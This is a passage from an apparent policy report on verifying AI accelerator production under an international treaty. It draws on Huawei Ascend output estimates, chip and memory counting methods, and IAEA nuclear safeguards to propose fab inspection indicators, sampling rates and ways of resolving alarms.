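- logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
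- CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM = accelerators × HBM per accelerator ÷ packaging yield

All three formulas include packaging yield because the dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost. Epoch AI multiplies the quantity of HBM by its price because the available figures for total supply are in dollars.

Based on Epoch AI's yield ranges, making a million of the two-die accelerators in the example would take 37,700 to 66,800 logic wafers, 63,100 to 65,800 interposer wafers and 8.1 to 8.4 million HBM stacks. Nearly all the uncertainty in these ranges comes from logic die yield. Epoch AI is also unsure how many packages fit on a wafer, so its full range for interposer wafers is wider.

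Epoch AI draws a value for each uncertain input, repeats the calculation 10,000 times and reports the median with a 90 percent interval, according to its FAQ. The intervals can be wide. For the first quarter of 2026, it estimates that Google received 310,000 TPU v7 accelerators (232,000 to 399,000) and 131,000 of the cheaper v6e (29,000 to 229,000).

These ranges could still be too narrow, because Epoch AI draws each input independently. If one analyst's mistake affects several inputs, the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The results can be far off, as when Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators. Amazon disclosed the next month that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI now uses that figure. The first estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number, although it drew on satellite images, company statements and reports about wafer orders.

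Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia in 2024 is 187,000 CoWoS wafers, close to the bank JP Morgan's 192,000. Their figures for Google are further apart, at 51,000 and 70,000, perhaps because JP Morgan's includes wafers for other customers of Broadcom, which helps Google make its accelerators.

The method has also picked up a real stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not match $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion HBM supply to the four big US designers. Chinese companies were rushing to buy Samsung's memory before the US controls, and Epoch AI values those purchases at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would explain about half to two-thirds of the gap. The unmatched amount fell to about $940 million in the next quarter. But Epoch AI already knew about the stockpiling from other reports when it interpreted the gap. An inspector with only the totals might have attributed it to smaller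 chip designers or an error in the estimates.

### Estimates of Huawei's Ascend output

Huawei's output is harder to check because outsiders cannot count parts at the factories, the yield of SMIC's DUV process is uncertain, and Huawei had stockpiled foreign dies and memory. Estimates of Huawei's capacity may have influenced US policy. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the Commerce Secretary cited a report that these estimates had been a factor in the decision to allow H200 sales to China.

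In May 2025 an analyst at Mizuho predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips that year (TechNode, *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges*, 2025). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). In September *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 805,000. Epoch AI's review also lists an estimate of 700,000 from the research firm Bernstein.

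Forecasts for 2026 vary even more. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million accelerators from all Chinese vendors, more than half of them from Huawei.

| Estimate | Year | Ascends | Main assumptions |
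|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | May exclude chips with foreign parts |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 2025 | 700,000 | 910C yield of about 30% |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 2025 | 700,000 | Half 910B, half 910C |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 2.9 million TSMC dies, 13 million foreign HBM stacks |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | About 2 million Chinese HBM stacks, no foreign ones, ample SMIC wafers |
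| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | 2026 | 600,000 (910C only) | Up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 | Over 1.06 million | Half of the Chinese total |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Foreign and Chinese HBM, and 750,000 accelerators without HBM |

A 910B has one logic die and four HBM stacks, and a 910C has twice as many of each. The 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2025 include 653,000 910Cs, so they contain about 1.46 million dies and 5.8 million stacks. If 80 percent of packages survive, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed 1.8 million dies and 7.3 million stacks. The roughly 500,000 Ascends of 2024 would have taken another 0.7 million dies. The two-year total of 2.5 million dies is less than the 2.9 million that Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained from TSMC, so Huawei could have made 805,000 Ascends whether SMIC's own line was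 working well or hardly at all.

The size of the die stockpile is in dispute. CSIS's government sources put it at more than 2 million dies, and its industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which gives about 750,000 working 910Cs, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. With 2.9 million dies, the same calculation gives almost 1.1 million. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo. At an assumed $10,000 each, that is 50,000 wafers with 4 million die sites. Two million good dies would mean a yield of 50 percent, and 2.9 million a yield of 73 percent. Both yields are plausible, so the value of the order doesn't show which stockpile estimate is right.

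The Commerce Department's number is the hardest to explain. Epoch AI suggests it may cover only chips made entirely within China. But Chinese companies were making very little HBM in 2025, so a count of all-Chinese accelerators should have been well below 200,000. If the official meant accelerators with dies from SMIC and memory from anywhere, he was far more pessimistic about SMIC than Patel and colleagues, who expected it to make enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascends that year.

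Later data from the market researcher IDC, reviewed by Reuters, put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 accelerators (The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*; Reuters story carried in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, 1 April 2026). That is within 1 percent of the 805,000 and four times the Commerce Department's number. This is an analyst's figure and not a factory count, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to make the official estimate correct. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies and Korean HBM in a 910C, which supports the idea that Huawei was drawing on a stockpile.

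The mix of models can't be determined from the total. By Epoch AI's ratings, Bernstein's even split would provide about 390,000 H100s' worth of computing power, compared with 550,000 for the mix in Patel and colleagues' estimate. The two estimates differ by 15 percent in units but by about 40 percent in computing power, which is probably what a treaty would limit.

The large gap between Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 and Epoch AI's comes mostly from which accelerators they count. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support about 240,000 Ascends, close to Patel and colleagues' 250,000 to 300,000. The other 1.26 million accelerators in Epoch AI's forecast are 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses no HBM, 430,000 910Cs with memory stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 others with newly smuggled memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models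 and expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

The stockpile part of Epoch AI's estimate is fragile because it is the difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in either causes a big error in the result. The estimate starts with 13 million stacks of 16 GB and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, which gives 166 million GB. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB, including losses in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei's share were 70 percent, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000, and at 90 percent it would be enough for 410,000. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs for smuggled memory, but calls that figure highly speculative because it inferred the amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors.

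SMIC's wafer supply seems unlikely to be the limit. Patel and colleagues and Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* both put its 2026 capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month. TrendForce cites a CSIS estimate of around 20 percent for the yield of large dies, and the yield formula gives 18 percent for the 910C's 665 mm² die if SMIC's phone processors yield 70 percent. The newer 950 series uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, and the same formula gives them a yield of 35 percent. At those yields, with 80 percent of packages surviving, Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends would need about 10,700 wafers a month, or 18 percent of SMIC's capacity.

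Counting die sites can also catch mistakes in estimates. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but those wafers hold only 1.6 million die sites before losses. Tom's Hardware gives the output as several million chips a year, which is possible.

Full-year figures that could settle the 2026 forecasts are not available yet. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, but that is compatible with every estimate in the table. Some forecasts also count different sets of accelerators. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites researchers who expected just under a million H200 sales to be more than twice China's output of comparable accelerators. That implies an output of fewer than 500,000, which probably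 excludes weaker accelerators such as the 950PR.

### Parts that never enter the count

Stockpiles make the counts unreliable from the first day of an agreement. Without trays or boxes, the 2.9 million dies and 13 million HBM stacks attributed to China would take up only about 2.5 cubic metres and fit in a small van. Inspectors cannot expect to find such a stock by searching buildings. They would have to estimate it from old sales and production records, and any error would carry over into every later count. A country could also declare the stock but use it up more slowly than it claims and keep the difference.

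The most sensitive check can't be used on accelerators without HBM, such as the 950PR. Inspectors can still match logic dies against substrates and finished packages, but they must again rely on the yield of the dies.

The counts also cannot detect a supply chain that the country keeps entirely outside the agreement. If an undeclared fab sends dies to an undeclared packager, which adds memory from an undeclared supplier, the counts at the declared sites still balance. China has some of the capacity this would require. Patel and colleagues estimated in their 2024 report on Chinese fabs that Huawei's network of affiliated companies would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They reported in 2025 that Chinese packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, were building capacity to make TSVs and stack memory, which would let CXMT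 send that work to several other sites.

A hidden supply chain becomes visible when its operator runs short of a part and has to get it from a declared site. Huawei did this with dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and both sellers had records of the shipments.

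## Recording a baseline and watching for change

Inspectors need a baseline record of a declared plant's normal state to notice when the plant has changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has long kept such records and sends inspectors back to check them, a practice it calls design information verification. Of the sites it inspects, uranium enrichment plants are the most similar to chip fabs, because in both the same machines can make a permitted product or a forbidden one.

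### How the IAEA checks an enrichment plant

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. An enrichment plant raises that share by passing uranium gas through cascades, groups of centrifuges joined by pipes. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to a few percent, and the IAEA classes anything at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. An operator who wanted weapons material could reconnect the pipes or run the product through the cascades again.

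A country has to declare a plant's design as soon as it decides to build. For an enrichment plant, it fills in the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2013) with flow diagrams, the points where the operator samples and measures, and a forward programme that gives the expected yearly throughput and the share of each feed and product. Inspectors visit during construction and walk through the building with detailed plans, looking for anything the drawings leave out.

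The agency also lists essential equipment, the machines the plant cannot operate without. Under the rules in the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a plant counts as capable of operating from the day this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that the operator has removed it or made it unusable.

The checks continue for the life of the plant. The agency re-examines the design information at least once a year, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). Its inspectors also make 4 to 14 unannounced visits a year to the cascade halls, typically entering within two hours of giving notice. They compare the pipes with reference photographs, look for new points where gas could be added or withdrawn, and may wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of highly enriched uranium.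 In newer plants they record the layout with a 3D laser scanner.

The agency schedules its inspections to try to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month, and of 75 kg in less enriched forms within a year. A fab agreement would likewise have to set a number of accelerators and a deadline for detecting them before anyone could say how often to visit.

### What carries over to a fab

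Much of this would work in a fab with little change. The operator could declare the building, the tools and the tracks between buildings, and inspectors could walk through and check them against the plans. The list of essential equipment would start with the EUV or immersion scanners. The forward programme may be the most useful part to copy, because it would commit the operator to a number of wafer starts for each product in the coming year.

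A fab can switch from phone processors to accelerators without moving any tools or changing which elements the wafers contain, whereas an enrichment plant that makes weapons material usually has altered pipes or leaves particles behind. The IAEA warns designers that flexible piping makes a plant's configuration harder to verify, and a fab is far more flexible than any enrichment cascade because an overhead track can take any box of wafers to any suitable tool. A yearly check of the layout could therefore find no changes even if the line made only accelerators.

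The IAEA's nuclear rule on essential equipment is still worth applying to chip fabs. Under that rule, a 3 nm fab that had switched to making only phone chips would still count as able to make accelerators for as long as its scanners remained there. MIRI's draft treaty would end monitoring at a converted plant. The IAEA's approach is safer because the fab would need only new masks and wafers to switch back.

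Inspectors would therefore have to spend less time on a fab's layout and more on the masks and wafers moving through it, and on the memory moving through the packaging plant.

### Baker's scheme

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed published outline of fab monitoring. It identifies ways a country could produce AI chips in secret and assigns several checks to each.

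To catch a fab that declares its machines honestly but understates its output, Baker suggests measuring production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring every exit. If a declared fab hid extra machines, inspectors could search for them, check the layout for secret rooms and look through suppliers' records for undeclared sales. The main tools for finding an undeclared fab would be satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections, in which inspectors may ask to enter almost any site in the country.

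The 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty is a precedent for monitoring factory exits. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left. They only had to examine objects large enough to hold a missile, but one person can carry a box of wafers with enough dies for hundreds of accelerators. Inspectors at a fab would therefore have to X-ray or open parcels and bags. Thirty inspectors at each of 20 sites would total 600 people.

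Baker concludes that there are good reasons to "tentatively consider" such a system highly reliable. He counts at least five layers of defence against chips ending up at undeclared locations and three against tampering, and notes that similar methods have a good record. Among nuclear verification systems, the strongest of each type has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier ones did. In Iraq, for example, inspectors checked declared sites while the government came close to building a bomb elsewhere.

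His verdict covers a whole system of fabs, data centres, warehouses and lorries, not just fab inspections. The scheme is also designed to catch chips that go missing. He leaves open which types of chip inspectors would have to monitor. A fab that reported its accelerators as phone processors would pass several of his checks, because its wafer count, tools and purchases would all look right.

In a 2026 Oxford study, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways to verify chips from design through manufacturing and were less optimistic, finding that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They also treat the industry's opacity as a main obstacle, and propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect each company's secrets. Their pessimism applies only partly to checks on what a line makes, because they studied tampering, which is harder to see than a chip's size. Opacity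 is fully an obstacle to these checks too, since inspectors need access to the mask log.

The two studies agree that inspectors need several layers of checks. Extra layers add less if the same falsification can defeat them all. If three independent checks would each catch a violation 60 percent of the time, at least one will catch it 94 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the fab's own production software and the operator falsifies the entries, the second and third checks add nothing. Inspectors should therefore take each record from a different company where they can, or from an instrument of their own.

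Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of starting fab inspections within a year as "high", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Those ratings are probably right about getting inspectors into fabs, but they are less informative about what inspectors should record there.

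### What to record for each indicator

Inspectors would leave the first visit with a tool list and a site plan. They could also record serial numbers and make a laser scan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests tagging parts with barcodes or radio tags, which would speed up later counts. A full check once a year, with unannounced partial checks in between, would match nuclear inspection practice.

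The closest nuclear equivalent to a register of a fab's tools is the itemised inventory that every site sends to the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar register for data centre hardware, but rates its feasibility as low until a central body exists that can demand it. A tool register for fabs would face the same problem.

An electronic log could use the masks' identity codes to record which mask the scanner loaded and when. Inspectors would compare the log with the declared products and check randomly chosen pods in the mask store once a month.

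*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and proposes machines that could print only one authorised design until a representative of an international body approved a change. The proposal is meant for making special security chips, but it could also work for ordinary chips on a line with four products. At a foundry with thousands of designs, the representative would constantly be approving new masks, and every delay would hold up a customer.

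**Die size.** The low-resolution camera station described earlier would photograph wafers from randomly chosen lots (boxes of 25 wafers that travel together). Inspectors should record each product's exact die dimensions, because the description "large die" would cover both a declared 750 mm² gaming chip and an undeclared 800 mm² accelerator. If both are square, the accelerator is 0.9 mm longer on each side, or nine pixels in the picture. To avoid detection, a cheat would have to design an accelerator with the same outline as a declared chip, and an infrared image could still reveal the substitution.

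**Destinations of wafers.** Each month, inspectors would compare the fab's loading-dock log with the packager's receipts. Chipmakers have their own reasons to keep such records. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a digital record that follows each chip from raw wafer to finished device, with digital signatures to prevent substitution.

Inspectors would take an opening inventory of HBM at the packaging plant and then log every delivery, because the count matching in the previous section depends most on these numbers.

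**Test equipment.** The register of probe cards and the count of high-power sockets change slowly enough for a check every three months.

**Meters.** Sealed meters at the site substation could report daily totals, which inspectors would review weekly.

| Indicator | How often | Strength as a sign of accelerators | Main look-alike | Secrecy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool register | Yearly, with surprise checks | Weak, but good for ruling a fab out | Phone processors on the same node | Medium: reveals capacity |
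| Mask store | Every load, with monthly checks | Weak for type, strong for timing | Any new chip | Medium: reveals launches |
| Die size | Monthly sample | Fairly strong for large dies, weak for small ones | Gaming and server chips | Medium: size of unreleased chips |
| Wafer destinations | Every shipment | Strong if the packaging line uses HBM, weaker at mixed contractors | Server processors | Medium: reveals customers and volumes |
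| HBM deliveries | Every delivery | Strongest, except for accelerators without HBM | Router and supercomputer chips | Low to medium: reveals volumes |
| Test equipment | Every three months | Moderate and falling | Server processors | Low |
| Meters | Daily totals | Very weak for type, strong for a stoppage | More wafers of any kind | Low for site totals, high for single tools |

No fab would show all seven indicators, because HBM arrives at a different site and the final test may take place at a third company. If an agreement gave inspectors access only to the fab, they would have a fairly good view of large dies but a poor view of the other signs of an accelerator.

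The first baseline is the easiest to corrupt. An operator who expects inspections could run gaming chips with very large dies throughout the first year so that accelerator wafers would look normal later, or declare old mask sets under the wrong product. Inspectors could guard against this by asking for records from before the negotiations, such as utility bills, tool invoices and customs papers, and by comparing the fab with others on the same process node.

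### How many lots to check

Inspectors can't look at every wafer, so they need to know how many to sample. If a fraction f of lots contains an undeclared product, the chance that n randomly chosen lots include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of lots are undeclared, checking 45 lots gives a 90 percent chance of catching the product, because the chance of missing it is 0.95^45, or 0.099. This formula assumes an unlimited supply of lots, so the true chance of catching it is very slightly higher on a line that starts 25,000 wafers, or 1,000 lots, a month. Baker uses the same calculation for chips in data centres.

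Five percent of that line's output, or 1,250 wafers a month, would provide enough dies for about 27,500 two-die accelerators, at 63 dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield. If accelerators made up only 1 percent of lots, inspectors would have to check 230 lots to catch them with the same confidence.

Inspectors can also sample repeatedly. If the line ran an undeclared product in 5 percent of its lots for three months and inspectors checked 45 new lots each month, the chance of missing it in all three samples would be about 0.1 percent. By then, the first of those wafers would only just be leaving the fab, and the accelerators would still be about ten weeks from shipping. If the product were in only 1 percent of lots, the same three samples would have a 74 percent chance of catching it.

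A one-off batch is harder to find. Making 10,000 accelerators takes about 18 lots, or 1.8 percent of a month's starts, and it would take about 127 checks in that month to have a 90 percent chance of finding one of those lots.

These figures assume that an inspector who sees an undeclared product recognises it. If half of the undeclared wafers passed as declared products, 45 checks would catch the 5 percent only 68 percent of the time, and inspectors would need 91 checks to reach 90 percent. If an accelerator and a gaming card used the same die, as Nvidia's L40S and RTX 4090 do, no number of checks would distinguish them.

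The sample also has to come from a complete list of lots. Enrichment plants use a system called a mailbox, in which the operator regularly files declarations that it can't change afterwards, and inspectors arrive at random to compare them with what is on the plant floor. A fab could file its list of lots every day in the same way, before it knew whether inspectors were coming. The fab could still omit lots, so inspectors would need to compare the list's total with the scanners' exposure logs and sometimes stop a box on the overhead track to check that its lot is listed.

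### How long a meter takes to show a change

A meter reading varies from week to week even if the fab changes nothing. Suppose the weekly electricity figure, after correction for season and declared wafer starts, typically scatters by 2 percent around its normal level. Averaging several weeks shrinks the scatter, and the number of weeks needed to detect a lasting shift is

weeks = (3.09 + 1.28)² × (noise ÷ shift)²

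The 3.09 corresponds to a false alarm rate of one test in 1,000, and the 1.28 to a 90 percent chance of catching a real shift. Detecting a 5 percent shift takes 19.1 × (2 ÷ 5)², or about 3 weeks. Detecting a 1 percent shift takes 19.1 × 4, or about 76 weeks.

An undeclared 10 percent change in wafer starts would shift the example line's electricity use by 5 percent, so a meter is a reasonable check on volume. But moving a quarter of its wafers from phone chips to accelerators would change electricity use by at most about 1 percent. A meter would need a year and a half to reveal that change, and in that time efficiency measures could easily shift electricity use by several times as much.

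The formula also assumes that inspectors know the normal level exactly. If they estimated it from a single year of readings, the error in that estimate would prevent them from detecting a 1 percent shift to this standard, however long they watched. They would need almost three years of readings before the change and three after it. For a 5 percent shift, a year of earlier readings is plenty.

If better correction cut the scatter to 1 percent, a 1 percent shift would take 19 weeks to detect. But weekly errors are rarely independent, because a heatwave or a maintenance campaign lasts longer than a week, so all the times given here are too short.

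False alarms also add up. Five meters at each of 20 sites, tested once a week, make 5,200 tests a year. At one false alarm per 1,000 tests, inspectors would have to investigate about five a year.

### Managed access

Nuclear operators also have secrets, which the IAEA accommodates through a compromise called managed access. Durst and colleagues describe how it works in an enrichment plant. The operator declares in advance which areas it wants to restrict and why. Casings hide the centrifuges' inner parts, which inspectors don't need to see, and operators can conceal instrument displays. Sensitive photographs and drawings stay at the plant, in a cabinet that the agency and the national authorities both seal. According to the IAEA, fixed inspection routes can keep proprietary technology out of sight while letting inspectors see the pipes they need to trace. It recommends curtains and covers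 only where restricting access is not enough.

Under managed access, the operator must still give credible assurance. If the operator hides too much, the agency usually first tries a second visit on clearer terms, but the matter can go to the national authorities and to the agency's Board of Governors.

A fab could adopt most of this. Inspectors would follow a marked route past the scanners with the recipe screens covered, and the reference photographs would stay on site under joint seal. Cameras would be harder to get approved. Operators and governments generally don't allow the IAEA to film inside cascade halls, so the fab cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose would probably be limited to the doors, the mask store and the loading dock.

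For die images, the parties could go further and have a jointly owned computer at the camera station compare each wafer with the declared outline and report only a match or a mismatch, so the inspector would never see the picture. That would suit the kind of data sharing Ilhan and colleagues have in mind, but each side would have to trust the computer. The parties could test it with reference wafers that have known dies, much as nuclear inspectors test their instruments with calibration standards. The reference wafers would be mixed in at random so that the computer could not treat them differently.

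The openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure, a problem that Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. In a fab, this tradeoff varies greatly by indicator. Counting HBM boxes reveals little that a supplier doesn't already know, while a gate-by-gate image could reveal a whole design. An agreement should therefore start with the checks that reveal least and reserve the intrusive ones for unresolved questions.

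### What it would cost the operator

Inspectors would do the most harm to a fab by stopping production. A line with 25,000 wafer starts a month finishes about 830 wafers a day, so at roughly $20,000 a wafer, each lost day costs about $17 million in sales. The yearly stocktake at an enrichment plant can take ten inspectors five working days, and a stoppage that long at the fab would cost over $80 million.

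Enrichment plants also keep their centrifuges running during a stocktake, because halting them would be uneconomic. Inspectors may therefore watch the operator swap the gas cylinders in use for others they have already checked. The fab has 75,000 to 100,000 unfinished wafers in 3,000 to 4,000 boxes at any time, and the only practical way to check them is to sample while production continues.

If each lot spends half an hour at the camera station (an assumed time), 45 lots a month would take about 23 hours, or three working days. Half an hour is about 0.02 percent of the time a lot spends in the fab. Two inspectors doing this every month at one line in each of 20 fabs would need 1,440 person-days a year, the work of about seven people. Adding travel, tool checks, and work at packaging plants and memory makers would multiply that several times, but the total would still be far below the 600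 people needed to guard every exit around the clock.

For comparison, the IAEA runs about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They worry more about recruiting inspectors than about numbers. IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, a fraction of what senior AI engineers earn. Fab inspectors would need the skills of lithography and process engineers, whom chipmakers also want, though the pay gap is probably smaller.

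Planning for inspectors when a fab is designed could reduce the cost. Durst and colleagues ask designers of enrichment plants to provide a controlled storeroom of about 4 by 4 metres, plus power and cabling. A fab would also need a camera station beside the overhead track. Companies are now designing the fabs of 2030, and adding a station to a working clean room later would be disruptive and expensive.

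### When the baseline should move

A healthy fab rarely stays the same for long. If the example line grew from 25,000 to 30,000 wafer starts, its electricity use would rise by about 10 percent, twice the smallest change a meter can detect in three weeks. A move from 5 nm to TSMC's first 3 nm process would add so many EUV layers that the same scanners could support only a little over half as many wafers. Masks, gas use and test equipment would also change.

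Nuclear rules require countries to report a modification when they decide on it, before the work begins. The IAEA also encourages operators to run formal change control, tracking every alteration to the plant or its procedures. Chipmakers already control changes strictly because an unapproved adjustment to one tool can ruin thousands of wafers. Inspectors could therefore ask for a short summary of an existing log. They would then compare each reading with the level predicted from the declared change rather than with last year's level.

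Inspectors should keep the original baseline and adjust it only for declared changes that they have checked. If they compared each month only with the one before, an operator could raise undeclared output by 1 percent a month without ever setting off an alarm, and after a year the increase would be nearly 13 percent. Comparing each month with the original baseline would let them see the accumulated increase.

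During a node upgrade, the tool and meter records are of little use for several months. Inspectors should check die dimensions, wafer destinations and HBM deliveries more often until the line has settled, because these don't depend on the process node. The upgrade would be a convenient time for a cheating operator to introduce an undeclared product, since everything else is changing too.

Inspection rules would also go out of date faster than in other fields. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the procedures for chemical weapons, written in 1997, are still largely valid, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Chip processes change at a similar pace. A list of indicators based on silicon interposers would already need revising to cover packages built on bridges or panels.

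### Who would judge an alarm

When the IAEA finds an unexplained difference, it first seeks an explanation. If the uranium missing from a plant's accounts contains nearly 75 kg of uranium-235, the agency can ask for more measurements. If the gap persists, it may declare an anomaly, report it in its annual review and take it to the Board of Governors.

Asking a fab to explain a change is useful because the explanation can be checked against other evidence. Baker recounts how Syria told the IAEA that a large purchase of the mineral barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping papers gave its purpose as acid filtration. If a fab said that an extra mask set replaced damaged masks, its explanation would likewise have to match the supplier's invoice, the scanner's log and the wafers. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to this kind of cross-checking between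 separate streams of information.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a stricter approach, in which a mismatch in inventories could trigger penalties such as loss of access to controlled parts. That seems too quick for fabs, because a small error in the assumed delay between fab and packager can produce a mismatch by itself, and an innocent company could then lose its supply of parts.

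The opposite danger is that nobody acts. Baker notes that the IAEA has rarely used its power to demand special inspections under its older agreements, because member states expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. After Russia began developing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, the United States took about five years to accuse it. Harack and colleagues add that a government may also delay because it doesn't want to reveal how it learned of a violation.

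Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend that anomalies trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. Their proposal is for data centres, but it also suits fabs, provided that the trigger leads to nothing more than a visit. An undeclared die on a sampled wafer might justify a visit within days, while a 5 percent rise in electricity use might justify only a letter. Someone must still judge whether the explanation is good enough, and a panel of engineers from several countries would be better placed to do so than a council of diplomats.

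The inspectors could come from rival governments or from a new organisation. In the database of 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors almost half the time. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone could rely on American and Chinese inspectors. But most leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, which is not a member state of the IAEA, so a body modelled on the agency would need a special arrangement to inspect them.

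If the panel cannot settle a case, the remaining option is to stop the line. Koopmanschap and Barten think halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track is feasible because so few fabs exist. But stopping a line over an ambiguous sign would be a severe penalty, since the same line may make the processors for a large share of the world's phones.
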